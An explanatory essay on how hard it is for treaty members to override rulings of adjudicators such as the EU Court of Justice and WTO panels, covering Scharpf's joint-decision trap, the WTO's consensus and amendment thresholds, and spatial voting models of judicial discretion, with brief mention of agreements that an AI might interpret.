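# Override thresholds and the reversibility of international adjudicators' rulings, from the EU and WTO to AI-enforced agreements

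## Treaties, adjudicators and the rules for overturning a ruling

States that sign a treaty often name an adjudicator to decide what the treaty requires if they later disagree. The adjudicator may be a standing court, a panel of experts convened for one dispute or, in some recent proposals, an AI system. Its rulings do not always match what the members thought they had agreed to. Members who dislike a ruling can sometimes override it, which means acting together to cancel it, narrow it or change its effect. The override threshold is the share of members who must consent, plus any other approvals the rules require.

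When the threshold for overturning a ruling is high, most members may dislike the ruling and still be unable to undo it. For example, a treaty might have 27 members and require all of them to agree to any change. If a court interprets one of its clauses in a way that 26 governments oppose and one finds useful, the 26 cannot overturn the ruling, because the remaining government can withhold its consent. Yet any of the 26 could have kept that interpretation out of the original treaty by refusing to sign. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf developed the best-known theory of this kind of deadlock, which he called the joint-decision trap. How often it makes rulings permanent in practice is disputed, and the answer matters for any future agreement whose members let an AI interpret it.

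### Why treaties need interpretation

Treaty negotiators use general words to cover cases they cannot foresee. They also use vague words on purpose, so that two governments that want different things can sign the same clause, each expecting to read it in its own way. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the customary rules for interpreting treaties. Under these rules, an adjudicator must look for the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Judges who emphasize purpose will tend to find broader obligations than judges who stay close to the words.

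A reading is expansive when it gives the members more obligations, or the adjudicator more authority, than the members meant to accept. The 1957 treaty that founded the European Economic Community banned import quotas between member states, along with "measures having equivalent effect". In 1974 the Community's court heard a case about traders who had brought Scotch whisky into Belgium without the British certificate of origin that Belgian law required. The judges read that phrase to cover any national trading rule that could hinder trade between member states, directly or indirectly, actually or potentially. The ban could then apply to a rule about labels or packaging, which few people would have called a quota.

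Whether a particular ruling deserves the label is often itself in dispute. The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) forbid rulings that "add to or diminish" the members' rights and obligations. Hart and Murrill (2021), in *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, set out the US government's complaint that the organisation's appeal judges had done this in disputes over subsidies, product standards and the extra duties that governments put on unfairly priced imports. Defenders of the judges replied that the texts are ambiguous and that treaty interpretation leaves room for choice. If the members never shared one intention, archival research cannot settle the matter. The override problem exists whether or not it is settled. The problem also arises when an adjudicator reads an obligation so narrowly that it has almost no effect, because members who want to restore the obligation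 need as many votes as they would to overturn a broad reading.

### Disobeying a ruling and overriding it

A government that loses a case can refuse to comply, but the ruling still stands. The adjudicator can apply the same reading in the next case, and the other members can still be held to it. In an override, the members collectively change the law itself, or at least its consequences.

Non-compliance also has consequences. A WTO member that keeps a measure the adjudicators have condemned is supposed to offer compensation, which Hart and Murrill explain means lower tariffs or other trade benefits rather than money. Without compensation, the winning side can get permission to retaliate, for instance by raising duties on the loser's exports. The EU's court can fine a state that ignores its judgments. A government that accepts these consequences can keep its policy for a time, but it has not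 changed the rule. If enough governments do the same, the ruling may no longer be followed in practice, though any later litigant can still invoke it.

Two other actions are easy to confuse with an override. A state can leave the treaty, as the United Kingdom left the EU in 2020, but the court's rulings still bind the remaining members. A state can also stop the adjudicator from working by blocking appointments to its vacant seats, which prevents new rulings but leaves the old ones in place.

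### The Court of Justice of the European Union

The Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets the law of the EU, which now has 27 member states. EU law consists of primary law, which is the treaties, and secondary law, which is the regulations and directives that the EU's institutions adopt under the treaties.

Many of the Court of Justice's most important rulings begin in national courts. Under the preliminary reference procedure, a national judge who meets a question of EU law can suspend the case and refer the question to the Court (the highest national courts generally must). The judge then decides the case in line with the Court's answer. The doctrine of direct effect, which the Court announced in 1963, lets private people and companies rely on sufficiently clear provisions of EU law before national judges. The doctrine of primacy, which followed in 1964, gives EU law precedence over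 conflicting national law. Neither doctrine was explicit in the treaty of the time, so both are standard examples of expansive reading. They also make disobedience harder, because a government that wants to ignore the Court may face challenges before its own judges.

### Dispute settlement at the WTO

The WTO has 166 members, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *How does the WTO's consensus-based decision-making process work?*. A government with a complaint must first try to settle it through consultations. If they fail, a panel of trade experts hears the case and issues a report. Until December 2019, either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven that could uphold, modify or reverse the panel's legal interpretations. Since then, it has had too few members to hear appeals. The Dispute Settlement Body, a committee of all the members, gives the report legal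 force by adopting it. It also monitors compliance and authorises retaliation.

Before 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, any one party could block the adoption of a panel report, including the party that had just lost. In 1988 the European Economic Community pointed out that this veto made the losing party judge and jury in its own case, but that without it the party might be bound by an interpretation it had never accepted. *Arrested norm development* (Lamp, 2025) takes this dilemma as its starting point. A panel report both settled a dispute and interpreted the treaty, and the same veto applied to both.

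The founders of the WTO tried to separate the adoption of dispute reports from control over the meaning of WTO law. They introduced negative consensus, under which the Dispute Settlement Body adopts a report unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Since the winner has no reason to agree, adoption is close to automatic. They also gave members a separate power, in Article IX:2 of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, to adopt binding interpretations of WTO law by a three-fourths majority.

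Both GATT and the WTO set a default that applies unless all members agree to depart from it. Under GATT, a disputed report had no legal force until all members accepted it, whereas under the WTO it has force unless all members reject it.

### The thresholds compared

The table lists the main ways members can, or once could, prevent or undo the effect of a ruling. The head counts are based on 27 EU states and 166 WTO members.

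| Route | What it can change | Whose consent it takes | Default condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU treaty revision (Article 48, Treaty on European Union) | The treaties, and any reading that rests on them | All 27 governments, then ratification by all 27 states | The Court's reading stands |
| New EU secondary law (ordinary legislative procedure) | A regulation or directive as the Court has read it | A Commission proposal; 55% of the states in the Council (15 of 27) with 65% of the EU's population; a majority in the European Parliament | The existing law stands, as the Court reads it |
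| GATT adoption of a panel report (until the WTO replaced it) | The legal force of one report | Every party, including the loser, to adopt it | The report has no legal force |
| WTO negative consensus | The legal force of one report | Every member, including the winner, to reject it | The report takes effect |
| WTO authoritative interpretation (Article IX:2) | The meaning of a provision | Three-fourths of the members (125); in practice, consensus | The adjudicators' reading stands |
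| WTO amendment, most provisions (Article X:3 and X:4) | The text | Consensus or, failing that, two-thirds (111) to put it forward; then acceptance by two-thirds | The old text and its reading stand |
| WTO amendment, entrenched provisions (Article X:2) | The rules on decisions and amendments, and certain core trade duties | Acceptance by all 166 members | The old text and its reading stand |
| WTO amendment of the dispute rules (Article X:8) | The powers and procedures of panels and the Appellate Body | Consensus | The old rules stand |

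The two EU routes differ widely. Article 48 of the consolidated treaty text (European Union, 2020) requires governments to agree on amendments by common accord. Every state must then ratify them under its own constitution, which can mean a vote in parliament and, in some countries, a referendum. If four-fifths of the states have ratified after two years and others have run into difficulties, the matter goes to the European Council of heads of state and government, which can discuss the amendment but cannot override a state that has not ratified it. A simplified procedure for the treaty provisions on internal policies skips the full conference of governments but still requires unanimity.

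Secondary law usually needs only a qualified majority of the states, a threshold above half and below unanimity. Four or more states can block a law if together they have more than 35% of the EU's population. In some fields, including taxation, the Council, where national ministers sit, must be unanimous. In most fields only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose legislation, so a Commission that likes a ruling can decline to start the process. Once it has made a proposal, the Council generally needs unanimity to amend the text against the Commission's wishes.

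The Court largely determines which of the two routes is open. If it has interpreted a directive, legislators can rewrite the directive. If it has based its ruling on a treaty article, a new directive contradicting that ruling would breach the treaty, and the Court could annul it. The judges' choice of legal ground can therefore raise the threshold from a qualified majority to all 27 states.

The WTO's written threshold for an authoritative interpretation looks moderate compared with the EU's for treaty revision. It takes 125 members to adopt an interpretation and 42 to block it. Lamp reports that the members have not adopted any in three decades, partly because of how the power works. Under the GATT, a party that disliked a panel's reading could block it alone by objecting when the report came up for adoption. A WTO member has to open a separate procedure, which for the main agreements on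 goods, services and intellectual property begins with a recommendation from the council in charge. It also has to propose its own reading to replace the adjudicators' and win over at least three-quarters of the membership. The members' other reasons for not using the power were political and concerned what each stood to gain or lose.

Members also may not use this power to get around the amendment rules. Naidu (2026), in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, concludes that an interpretation that in substance rewrote the text could be challenged as a disguised amendment. Opponents of an override can therefore argue that the adjudicator's reading was simply what the text meant, so overriding it would amend the text. The United States has nonetheless proposed using Article IX:2 to establish that each member decides for itself when its security interests justify a trade restriction,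 leaving adjudicators only to record the claim.

Amending the treaty is slower. Members must first spend at least 90 days seeking consensus on whether to put a proposed amendment forward for acceptance. After that, a two-thirds majority can put it forward without consensus. An amendment that alters rights and obligations binds only the members that accept it, so a government that benefits from a ruling can refuse an amendment that would overturn it. A three-fourths majority can decide that the amendment is so important that members who haven't accepted it may leave the WTO but need the other members' consent to stay.

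All the parties to a treaty can also agree later on what it means, which lawyers call a subsequent agreement. This is less formal than either route, requires no set procedure and can happen even in a technical committee. Adjudicators must take the agreement into account, but it is one of several considerations and need not settle the question.

All these figures understate the difficulty, because WTO members do not vote. Article IX:1 tells them to decide by consensus, which exists when no member present formally objects, and to vote if consensus fails. According to the law firm Steptoe, they have never used the voting provision. Governments that might win one vote fear losing later ones, and many value the leverage of a veto. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) linked the practice of not voting to members' inability to respond to legal interpretations they reject.

 

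WTO members now disagree about whether the fallback to voting still exists. Australia argues that the text still allows voting and that the veto rests on practice alone. The African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific states answer, in Naidu's account, that about three-quarters of a century of constant practice has made consensus the operative rule. Changing the rule in Article IX would require acceptance by all 166 members, including those that value the veto most.

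The Dispute Settlement Body must make its decisions by consensus. On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, asked to begin filling the empty seats on the Appellate Body, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The group was making the proposal for the 102nd time, and the United States again refused, so the selection process could not start. Those 132 governments make up about 80% of the membership, more than Article IX:2 requires for a binding interpretation of WTO law.

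The written rules show what members can do, but not how often a ruling survives because the threshold for overturning it is high. Governments may leave a ruling alone because they have come to like it, and judges may avoid rulings they expect governments to reverse. Four kinds of evidence help distinguish these possibilities: theories of bargaining and voting, statistical studies that compare court rulings with governments' positions, case histories from the EU and the WTO, and published drafts of agreements on AI, whose override rules can still change.

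## Scharpf's joint-decision trap and its extension to courts

Scharpf's theory was originally about decisions made by governments. In the early 1980s he wanted to know why the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, had not grown into a federal state like the United States, as many supporters had hoped, and why national governments had not taken their powers back, as sceptics had expected. In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) traced the stalemate to the way the governments made decisions together. He had seen similar problems in West Germany, where he and his colleagues had studied programmes that the federal government ran jointly with the states, or Länder.

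The trap arises when central decisions depend directly on the consent of member governments and that consent must be unanimous or nearly so. The governments' direct participation matters because they have their own interests to defend. American senators answer to their state's voters, whereas the German Bundesrat, the second chamber of the federal legislature, represents the Länder governments, which look after their own budgets and powers as well as their voters.

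Scharpf argued that near-unanimity tends to develop wherever governments take part in this way, even if the law allows a majority to decide. In a small group that meets repeatedly, a cautious government would rather keep a veto than win today's vote and risk losing the next one. He thought the habit might not form in a very large group, where getting everyone to agree takes too much effort, but the WTO's 166 members have kept it.

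### The German joint programmes

In 1969 West Germany changed its constitution to let the federal government and the eleven Länder share the planning or funding of university buildings, hospitals, farm modernisation and subsidies for industry in weaker regions. The regional subsidies began well. The governments agreed on economic criteria and used statistical models to choose which areas to subsidise, mainly along the eastern border and in places with little industry.

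The recession after 1974 hit some of the old industrial regions hardest. They had been too prosperous to qualify for help, and their unemployment now rose well above that of many rural areas that did qualify. The governments could not agree to redistribute the money, so the federal government could only pay for extra programmes, first for regions that depended on car-making and later for steel and shipbuilding regions, while the old subsidies continued. Regions were soon competing again to attract firms with public money, which was the problem the joint programme had been set up to solve.

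Education policy stalled even though a joint plan for schools needed the approval of only nine of the eleven Länder prime ministers. Progressive and conservative governments fought over successively weaker drafts and abandoned the project in 1982. Ministries in other fields learned to avoid such fights by seeking near-unanimity even where a majority would have been enough. Länder that stood to gain from a proposal refused to vote with the federal government until almost all the others agreed. The Federal Constitutional Court later made unanimity a legal requirement for some of the programmes, but by then the governments were already practising it.

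Still, these programmes were not permanent. They fell from 11.2% of federal spending in 1977 to 7.4% in 1983, and hospital finance left the joint system in 1984. A government can shrink a spending programme it pays for because the programme needs new money every year. Legal rules are easier to preserve by doing nothing, since they need no such renewal.

### The Common Agricultural Policy

Scharpf's main European case was the Common Agricultural Policy (CAP), which took 65% of Community spending in 1984. The Community set minimum prices for farm products, and a common fund bought whatever farmers could not sell at those prices. The policy began as a bargain between France and West Germany. France had productive farms and got access to the whole European market. West Germany wanted to protect its farmers, who got prices close to the high ones they already had.

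Those prices were far above both the world level and the cost of producing food in Europe's best farming regions. Large surpluses followed. The annual cost of the guarantees rose from more than 6 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984, yet many small farmers stayed poor.

Scharpf did not blame the voting rule for the original decision. West Germany had itself insisted on the high prices, even though it paid more into the Community budget than it received and so had reason to keep the policy cheap. The governments all underestimated how much the surpluses would grow. By the time they realized this, any change needed the consent of the countries that gained from the policy.

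Member states did agree on a partial reform in 1984. The Common Agricultural Policy (CAP) was running out of money, and giving the Community a larger share of value-added tax also required unanimity. This time the countries that benefited needed the consent of the countries that paid, and Britain was threatening to leave. The reform set fairly loose quotas on milk production and cut some of the subsidies and levies at internal borders. The voting threshold had not changed, but without a deal the policy would have gone bankrupt.

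### The default condition

Scharpf calls what happens if members fail to agree the default condition, or reversion rule, an idea he took from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. It explains how a unanimity rule that protects every member when they make an agreement can later trap them in it.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had made the best-known case for unanimity in 1962, arguing that a decision requiring everyone's consent should leave nobody worse off. This works for a first agreement because each state remains free to act on its own if the talks fail, so it will sign only if it expects to do at least as well inside the agreement as outside it. Some states may need a payment to join, but none has to accept a loss.

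Once the agreement is running and members cannot easily leave, a failure to agree leaves the existing policy in force instead of returning them to that freedom. As circumstances change, the policy becomes less suitable, but a single member that still prefers it can block its repeal.

Suppose ten states adopt a policy from which each gains 1 a year. Conditions change, and nine of the states now lose 3 a year each under the policy, while the tenth still gains 1. Together the ten lose 26 a year. Any of the nine could have blocked the policy if it had had these effects at the start, but now the tenth can keep it in place by refusing to repeal it.

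The nine could try to buy the tenth state out. A payment of 2 a year would be worth more to it than the policy, and would cost the nine far less than the 27 they are losing. Without transaction costs, self-interested states should always find such a deal, a result known as the Coase theorem. Scharpf therefore has to explain why they sometimes fail, and he argues that many losses are hard to compensate. A government may see a reform as a loss of sovereignty, which it cannot put a price on. It may know exactly what it will lose from the reform but have only a vague idea of what it will gain. In bad times, members may focus so much on avoiding their own losses that they overlook a larger one they share.

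Members may also have given up the right to deal with the problem alone, because a common market cannot work if each government regulates trade as it likes. If they then fail to agree on a common policy, they can end up with neither a European solution nor national ones.

### Bargaining and problem solving

Scharpf thought that whether unanimity leads to bad policy depends on how members negotiate. In what he called problem solving, they look for the best way to reach a common goal and keep that question separate from who pays and who gains. A member may accept a loss without immediate compensation. In bargaining, each member agrees only if the proposal would leave it at least as well off as the default condition.

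A third style, confrontation, relies on threats and pressure. It suits a member that is happy with things as they are, but it rarely helps members that want change, since they eventually need their opponents' consent. The main exception is a credible threat to leave. Scharpf credited both Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher with winning significant policy changes that way. A government known to be committed to the Community cannot make that threat credibly.

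Problem solving requires trust, which is easier to find among people who share an identity or face a common danger. Trust can easily be lost when one government honestly disagrees about the group's goals, because the others may mistake this for selfishness and act selfishly in return. Scharpf suspected that bargaining was the only stable style in the long run.

The German negotiators developed some rules of fairness. They usually divided federal money by a simple formula such as population. If they could not treat everyone equally, they made sure no Land received less in absolute terms than it had before. The second rule prevented conflict, but it also made existing payments the minimum any Land would accept.

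### Why members do not change the rules

Scharpf found that governments that kept getting poor results did not lower the threshold because they had more urgent things to do. In the 1970s the German federal government needed the help of the Länder against unemployment and inflation. The Länder led by opposition parties never flatly refused, but they asked for money and influence in return. The federal share of tax revenue fell from 53% in 1970 to 48% in 1983. To stop this, the federal government would have had to risk a complete breakdown in cooperation over the rules, and it always had a pressing problem that made the risk too great.

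Governments in the Community behaved much the same way. Those that wanted more European policy still held on to their vetoes, and those that wanted less would sooner accept a policy they disliked than a weaker veto. Scharpf concluded that a joint-decision trap tends to produce worse policy than a single government with similar resources could, and that everyone with the power to change it prefers it to the available small reforms. Members might still escape through a large reform that imposed short-term losses, an outside shock, or a collapse in performance so severe that even the beneficiaries wanted change.

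Scharpf underestimated the Single European Act of 1986, which extended qualified-majority voting to much of the legislation needed for the single market. Based on the German evidence, he doubted that the change would make much difference, because he expected governments to go on protecting one another's vetoes. But a wave of legislation followed. In *Community and Autonomy*, a collection of his essays, Scharpf (2010) admitted to his shame that he had not anticipated it.

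### Adding courts to the theory

The 1988 article also left out courts almost entirely. Scharpf filled the gap in later work and returned to the theory in a 2006 article, "The Joint-Decision Trap Revisited". He came to distinguish political from non-political ways of making European policy. In the political mode, governments have vetoes or near-vetoes, so the trap can operate. In the non-political mode, bodies such as the Court of Justice and the European Central Bank can act within their mandates without the governments' consent. The Commission can do the same when it enforces competition law.

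The joint-decision trap can stop governments from undoing a Court ruling, though it does not stop the Court from making one. Before the 1974 case about Scotch whisky, Belgium could keep demanding a certificate of origin unless the Community adopted a law against it. After the ruling, Belgium could not enforce that requirement against the traders concerned unless the members voted to change the law. The ruling reversed the default, so the high voting threshold that had protected governments from new common rules now made it hard for them to override the Court's interpretation.

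Every member agreed to the CAP at the start, even if some later regretted it, but a court ruling needs no government's agreement. The members consented to the Court's power to interpret the treaty, but not to each interpretation, so the argument that unanimity leaves nobody worse off does not apply to the Court's rulings.

National courts also make law by interpreting it, but Scharpf thought it important that elected politicians can respond more easily to them than to the EU's court. A national parliament can usually rewrite a statute by an ordinary majority, and most countries can amend their constitution by a larger one. Both thresholds are higher in the EU. George Tsebelis later developed a more general theory of such obstacles, in which a veto player is any actor whose consent is necessary for a change.

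*De-Constitutionalization and Majority Rule* (Scharpf, 2016) describes the "practical irreversibility" of rulings that rest on the treaties. People and companies that would gain from a broader reading of the treaties keep bringing cases, and some win. Governments cannot reverse the rulings they dislike, so the limits on national policy tend to tighten over time.

Governments have tried to protect some policies by amending the EU treaties to reserve much of education, health care and industrial relations for the member states. But according to Scharpf, the Court held that states must respect the treaty's market freedoms even when they use powers the EU does not have. Meeting the threshold for an amendment may therefore not be enough to protect a policy, because the same court will interpret the new text.

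A high override threshold does not stop judges from changing their own minds. In the early 20th century the US Supreme Court struck down many economic regulations, including a federal law against trade in goods made with child labour. It also blocked important parts of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Roosevelt won a landslide in 1936, and a plan to add judges to the Court seemed imminent. In 1937 the Court reversed course without a constitutional amendment. Scharpf thought a similar reversal unlikely in the EU, whose court faces no comparable political majority.

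### Removing national rules and making common ones

Courts can remove national barriers to trade more easily than they can create common rules. Economists call the first negative integration and the second positive integration. A court can carry out much of the first by declaring national rules unlawful, but the second usually requires legislation, and so the consent of governments. A state can therefore lose a national rule in court long before the members agree on a replacement.

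States can agree on some common rules more easily than others. Trade law generally lets a state keep out a product it considers dangerous. If states have different safety standards for power tools, manufacturers cannot sell the same tool everywhere, so every government has something to gain from a common standard. States with strict standards can insist that the common one be strict too, because without a deal they can keep their own.

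States share fewer interests when they regulate how goods are made. A government cannot usually turn away a power tool because the workers who made it were poorly paid. Countries with lower wages or weaker labour laws therefore gain from having no common rule, and they can vote against one. Scharpf used this distinction to explain why the EU made more progress on product standards than on labour relations or company taxes.

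Court rulings sometimes make legislation easier. In the *Cassis de Dijon* case of 1979, the Court held that a drink lawfully sold in one member state should generally be allowed into the others. Governments that had resisted common standards might now have to admit goods made to other countries' standards. This made failure to agree less attractive to those governments, and some came to prefer a common standard. The Commission used the ruling to build support for the Single European Act.

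Scharpf expected the imbalance to push economic policy as a whole towards freer markets. Countries that already had liberal economies had few rules for the Court to remove, so the greatest pressure fell on countries such as Germany and Sweden, where public bodies, unions and employers' associations had a larger role. These differences also make an override harder, because a government whose own policies are safe has little reason to help reverse the ruling. The pressure has limits, however, because the Court accepts some national restrictions if it finds that they serve a legitimate purpose and go no further than necessary.

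### The effort needed to reach agreement

The revised theory also had to explain how the EU can pass so many laws. One reason is that the Commission can draft a proposal, ask each government what it would accept, and adjust the text, so governments do not have to negotiate everything with one another.

A simple count gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose N governments have *a* options each. If every government has to weigh each of its options against each option of every other government, the effort grows with N(N − 1)a². If a central proposer deals with the governments one at a time, the effort grows with N·a. With 27 governments and three options each, the first arrangement takes 27 × 26 × 9, or 6,318, comparisons and the second takes 81. For the six founding states, the figures would have been 270 and 18.

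These numbers measure the work of finding a deal, not the chance that one exists. A skilled proposer can save governments thousands of comparisons and still fail if a government with a veto prefers the default condition. The count does show that when the Commission declines to propose an override, governments also lose the body best placed to organise an agreement.

By 2016 Scharpf accepted that the EU passed more effective legislation than a simple model of vetoes would predict. Governments trade concessions across subjects. The Commission can move a dispute to a different forum, choose a legal basis with a lower voting threshold, or threaten court action to divide opponents. These tactics work best when governments disagree about details, and less well when a proposal would seriously harm a party whose vote it needs.

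### Proposed remedies

Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's constitutional court, has proposed taking most economic policy out of the EU treaties while keeping the rules about institutions, powers and basic rights that national constitutions normally contain. Most other provisions would become ordinary EU law, which legislators could change without a treaty amendment. Scharpf's narrower proposal would let litigants rely on the treaty's market freedoms only where EU legislation had put them into effect, though they could still challenge discrimination against foreigners. Where the EU had not legislated, member states would decide.

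Either proposal would first need a treaty amendment, so any state that benefits from the current case law could block it. An amendment also would not remove the existing legislation, much of which repeats the Court's rulings. A government that wanted to change one of those laws would still have to persuade many other governments that the issue mattered.

A second approach is to let individual states depart from a common rule under political supervision. Scharpf suggested that a state could take a rule to the European Council if the rule interfered with an important national concern. In a later version, the state would notify the Commission of a planned law that conflicted with EU legislation, and the Parliament and the Council could refuse permission. Defenders of the common rule would then need the votes to enforce it, instead of opponents needing the votes to change it, as they do now.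 Scharpf preferred this to letting national constitutional courts decide for themselves, as Germany's court claimed the right to do in 2009. He warned that little might remain of European law if the courts of all 27 states made their own exceptions.

Scharpf's most radical proposal was to let simple majorities pass EU laws, while allowing states in the minority to opt out. He illustrated it with seven governments, A to G, whose preferred policies lie along a line. A wants to move one way from the current policy and the other six want to move the opposite way, by different amounts. Under unanimity, A blocks any change the other six want. Under majority rule, they adopt the policy preferred by D, the government in the middle, and all except A like it better than the current one. With an opt-out, the six can go ahead and A can keep the current policy.

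Opt-outs fail where a law works only if everyone follows it. Scharpf would have let the sponsors of such a law choose the existing procedure, or withdraw their proposal if too many states opted out. He acknowledged that supporters of a uniform European legal order would dislike the result, but argued that EU law already varied between states and that many opt-outs would probably be temporary.

An opt-out is also less useful for undoing a ruling than for passing a new law. Suppose only one state likes a ruling, because it requires the other 26 to do something for that state. If that state opts out of the override, the others may still have to do it. WTO amendments that bind only the members that accept them have the same weakness.

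The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik disputes how much needs remedying. As Scharpf summarises his position, most EU decisions concern matters that voters care little about, and elected national governments can represent their interests. In *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, Moravcsik and Sangiovanni point out that Scharpf accepts extensive delegation to unelected bodies. All advanced democracies give such bodies some power over constitutional disputes, central banking, criminal prosecution and technical administration, so a court's independence from governments is not a sufficient objection to it. Scharpf has to show that the EU's court is harder to correct than those bodies are, and that the difference matters. The treaty thresholds support the first point, but the second depends on how often governments want to correct the Court and cannot.

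### What would count against the theory

Applied to courts, the theory predicts that a ruling can survive the opposition of most members if changing the text on which it rests requires unanimity. For this to happen, at least one member must prefer the ruling to the proposed alternative, and the others must be unable to compensate that member, put enough pressure on it or leave without losing much. The theory also predicts that overrides are more common where the threshold is lower, and that members find it hard to lower the threshold.

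It would count against the theory if members that gained from treaty-based rulings regularly let the others overturn them. It would also count against the theory if governments overturned rulings no more often when they needed fewer votes, even though opposition to them was just as strong, because something other than the threshold would then be keeping the rulings in place. The survival of a ruling that most governments like is not evidence for the trap.

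Scharpf gives another reason so many rulings survive. The Court changes the law through individual cases, often with technical or even trivial facts, and political parties, unions and newspapers may not notice. Governments that object usually comply anyway, because open defiance would conflict with their own legal systems. A lower override threshold would not help much if few governments tried to override rulings.

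The full theory does not apply to every group that decides by consensus. Scharpf excluded one-off negotiations and groups that members can leave easily. He also excluded groups whose members expect one another to pursue only their own interests, such as cartels, or unions and employers negotiating over pay. In his view, groups of this last kind are not trapped, because their members came to bargain. The WTO may be a poor test by that standard, since governments go there largely to seek advantages for their own exporters. But the argument about the default condition does not depend on their motives, because a ruling stands whenever the members cannot agree to override it.

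## A voting model of how thresholds free adjudicators from override

Scharpf explained why governments that need one another's consent often cannot change a policy. A simple voting model shows how much freedom this gives an adjudicator. Brian Marks built an early version in 1988 to study the US Supreme Court and Congress, and others then used it to compare countries. In *Comparative judicial discretion*, Cooter and Ginsburg (1996) argued that judges have more discretion where legislators are less likely to repeal their decisions. The likelihood of repeal depends partly on how many vetoes a new law must clear. To test this, they looked at who had introduced strict liability for injuries from consumer products, a rule that makes manufacturers pay even if they were careful. Where the courts alone had introduced it, Cooter and Ginsburg rated judicial discretion as high. The results fitted the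 theory, though Tsebelis calls the measure "brilliant (but limited)" in *Constitutional Rigidity and Judicial Independence*.

The political scientists George Tsebelis and Geoffrey Garrett applied the same reasoning to the EU's court in *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union* (2001).

### The basic model

In the model, the possible readings of a clause lie along a line, from the narrowest on the left to the broadest on the right. Each member has a preferred reading and likes other readings less the further they are from it. The adjudicator rules first. The members can then replace the ruling with any other reading if enough of them agree. In this first version, everyone knows everyone else's position, voting costs nothing, and members obey any ruling they do not replace.

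The *n* members are numbered from 1, who wants the narrowest reading, to *n*, who wants the broadest. An override takes *q* votes, where *q* is more than half of *n*. A ruling is safe from override if it lies anywhere from the preferred reading of member *n* − *q* + 1 to that of member *q*.

If a ruling is broader than member *q* wants, members 1 to *q* would all prefer a slightly narrower one, and they have enough votes to get it. If the ruling is exactly as broad as member *q* wants, at most *q* − 1 members can gain from a narrower reading, which is too few to get it. Counting the same way from the other end gives the lower limit. The rulings between the two limits are the adjudicator's zone of discretion.

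Suppose seven members' preferred readings are spaced evenly along a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean more integration. If an override takes all seven votes, every ruling from 1 to 7 is safe. If it takes six, rulings from 2 to 6 are safe, and if it takes five, rulings from 3 to 5 are. With a simple majority of four, only a ruling at 4 is safe, because four members can agree to move any other ruling towards the middle. Tsebelis and Garrett note that most scholars assume the EU's court wants more integration than any government does. Such a court would choose the highest safe ruling, which is 7 under unanimity, 6 with six votes, 5 with five and 4 with a simple majority.

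The zone also depends on how much the members disagree. If their preferred readings were 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, unanimity would protect only rulings from 3 to 5, the same zone as a five-vote rule gives when the members range from 1 to 7. New members whose views lie outside the existing range can therefore widen an adjudicator's discretion even if the voting rule stays the same.

### How far an override can go

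A high threshold also limits how far an override can move the adjudicator's reading, which Cooter and Gilbert (2022), in *Public Law and Economics*, call the incrementalism principle. Suppose the adjudicator misjudges the members and rules at 8, broader than any of them wants. Under unanimity, the member at 7 must agree to the replacement, and will reject anything at 6 or below because 8 is at least as close to 7. The members can therefore move the reading only to between 6 and 8. With six votes they could bring it down almost to 4, and with five almost to 2.

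This affects how long a broad reading lasts. Suppose a ruling at 7 has survived for years under unanimity, and six of the seven members now want a reading of 1. They can't narrow the ruling until the seventh member also changes its position. If that member moves from 7 to 6.5, the six can narrow the ruling, but only to a little above 6.

A ruling can also prevent changes that the members were about to make. Suppose the established reading is 1 and an override takes five votes. The members could agree on any reading up to 5, and might settle on 4. If the adjudicator moves the reading to 5 first, only four members will vote to bring it back to 4, so it stays at 5. A smaller move, to 2.5, also prevents the members from settling on 4, because the broadest reading that could then win five votes is just below 3.5. Cooter and Gilbert point out that legislators' failure to reverse a court is therefore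 weak evidence that they agree with it.

### Reversing the default

So far, the ruling has stood unless enough members voted to replace it. Suppose instead that it lapses, restoring the earlier reading of 2, unless enough members vote to confirm it. If confirmation takes all seven votes, no ruling broader than 2 can survive, because the members at 1 and 2 both prefer the earlier reading. The threshold is still unanimity, but the adjudicator, who could previously impose a reading of 7, now cannot broaden the clause at all.

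| Votes needed | Broadest ruling that survives if members must vote to override it | Broadest ruling that survives if members must vote to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 7 | None broader than the earlier reading of 2 |
| 6 of 7 | 6 | None broader than the earlier reading of 2 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | Just below 4 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | Just below 6 |

An adjudicator's freedom therefore depends on both the threshold and whether members vote to override or to confirm. Raising the threshold gives the adjudicator more freedom under an override rule and less under a confirmation rule. When four votes are required, the confirmation rule allows a broader ruling than the override rule does, because members can choose only between the ruling and the earlier reading, and the member at 4 prefers anything below 6 to a reading of 2. If a majority could amend the ruling after confirming it, they would bring it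 back to 4.

The effect of a confirmation rule also depends on the earlier reading. If the earlier reading had been 0, narrower than any member wanted, all seven would confirm a ruling anywhere between 0 and 2. GATT's requirement that every party accept a panel report worked like the top row of the last column, as long as at least one party preferred having no ruling. Scharpf's argument about the default condition also rests on the fact that unanimity protects whichever outcome applies when members fail to agree.

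### The odds of unanimity

Larger groups are less likely to reach unanimity. Suppose each member has a 95% chance of accepting a particular reversal, independently of the others. The chance that all 27 EU states accept it is 0.95 to the 27th power, or about 25%. For all 166 WTO members, the chance is about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Each WTO member would have to be about 99.6% likely to accept for the group to have an even chance of unanimity. By contrast, if each member has a 95% chance of accepting, the chance that at least 125 of the 166 do so, enough for the WTO's three-fourths rule, is almost 100%.

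But governments do not decide independently. They face the same economic shocks, follow their allies and dislike being the only one to object. If all 27 always decided alike, the chance of unanimity would be 95% instead of 25%.

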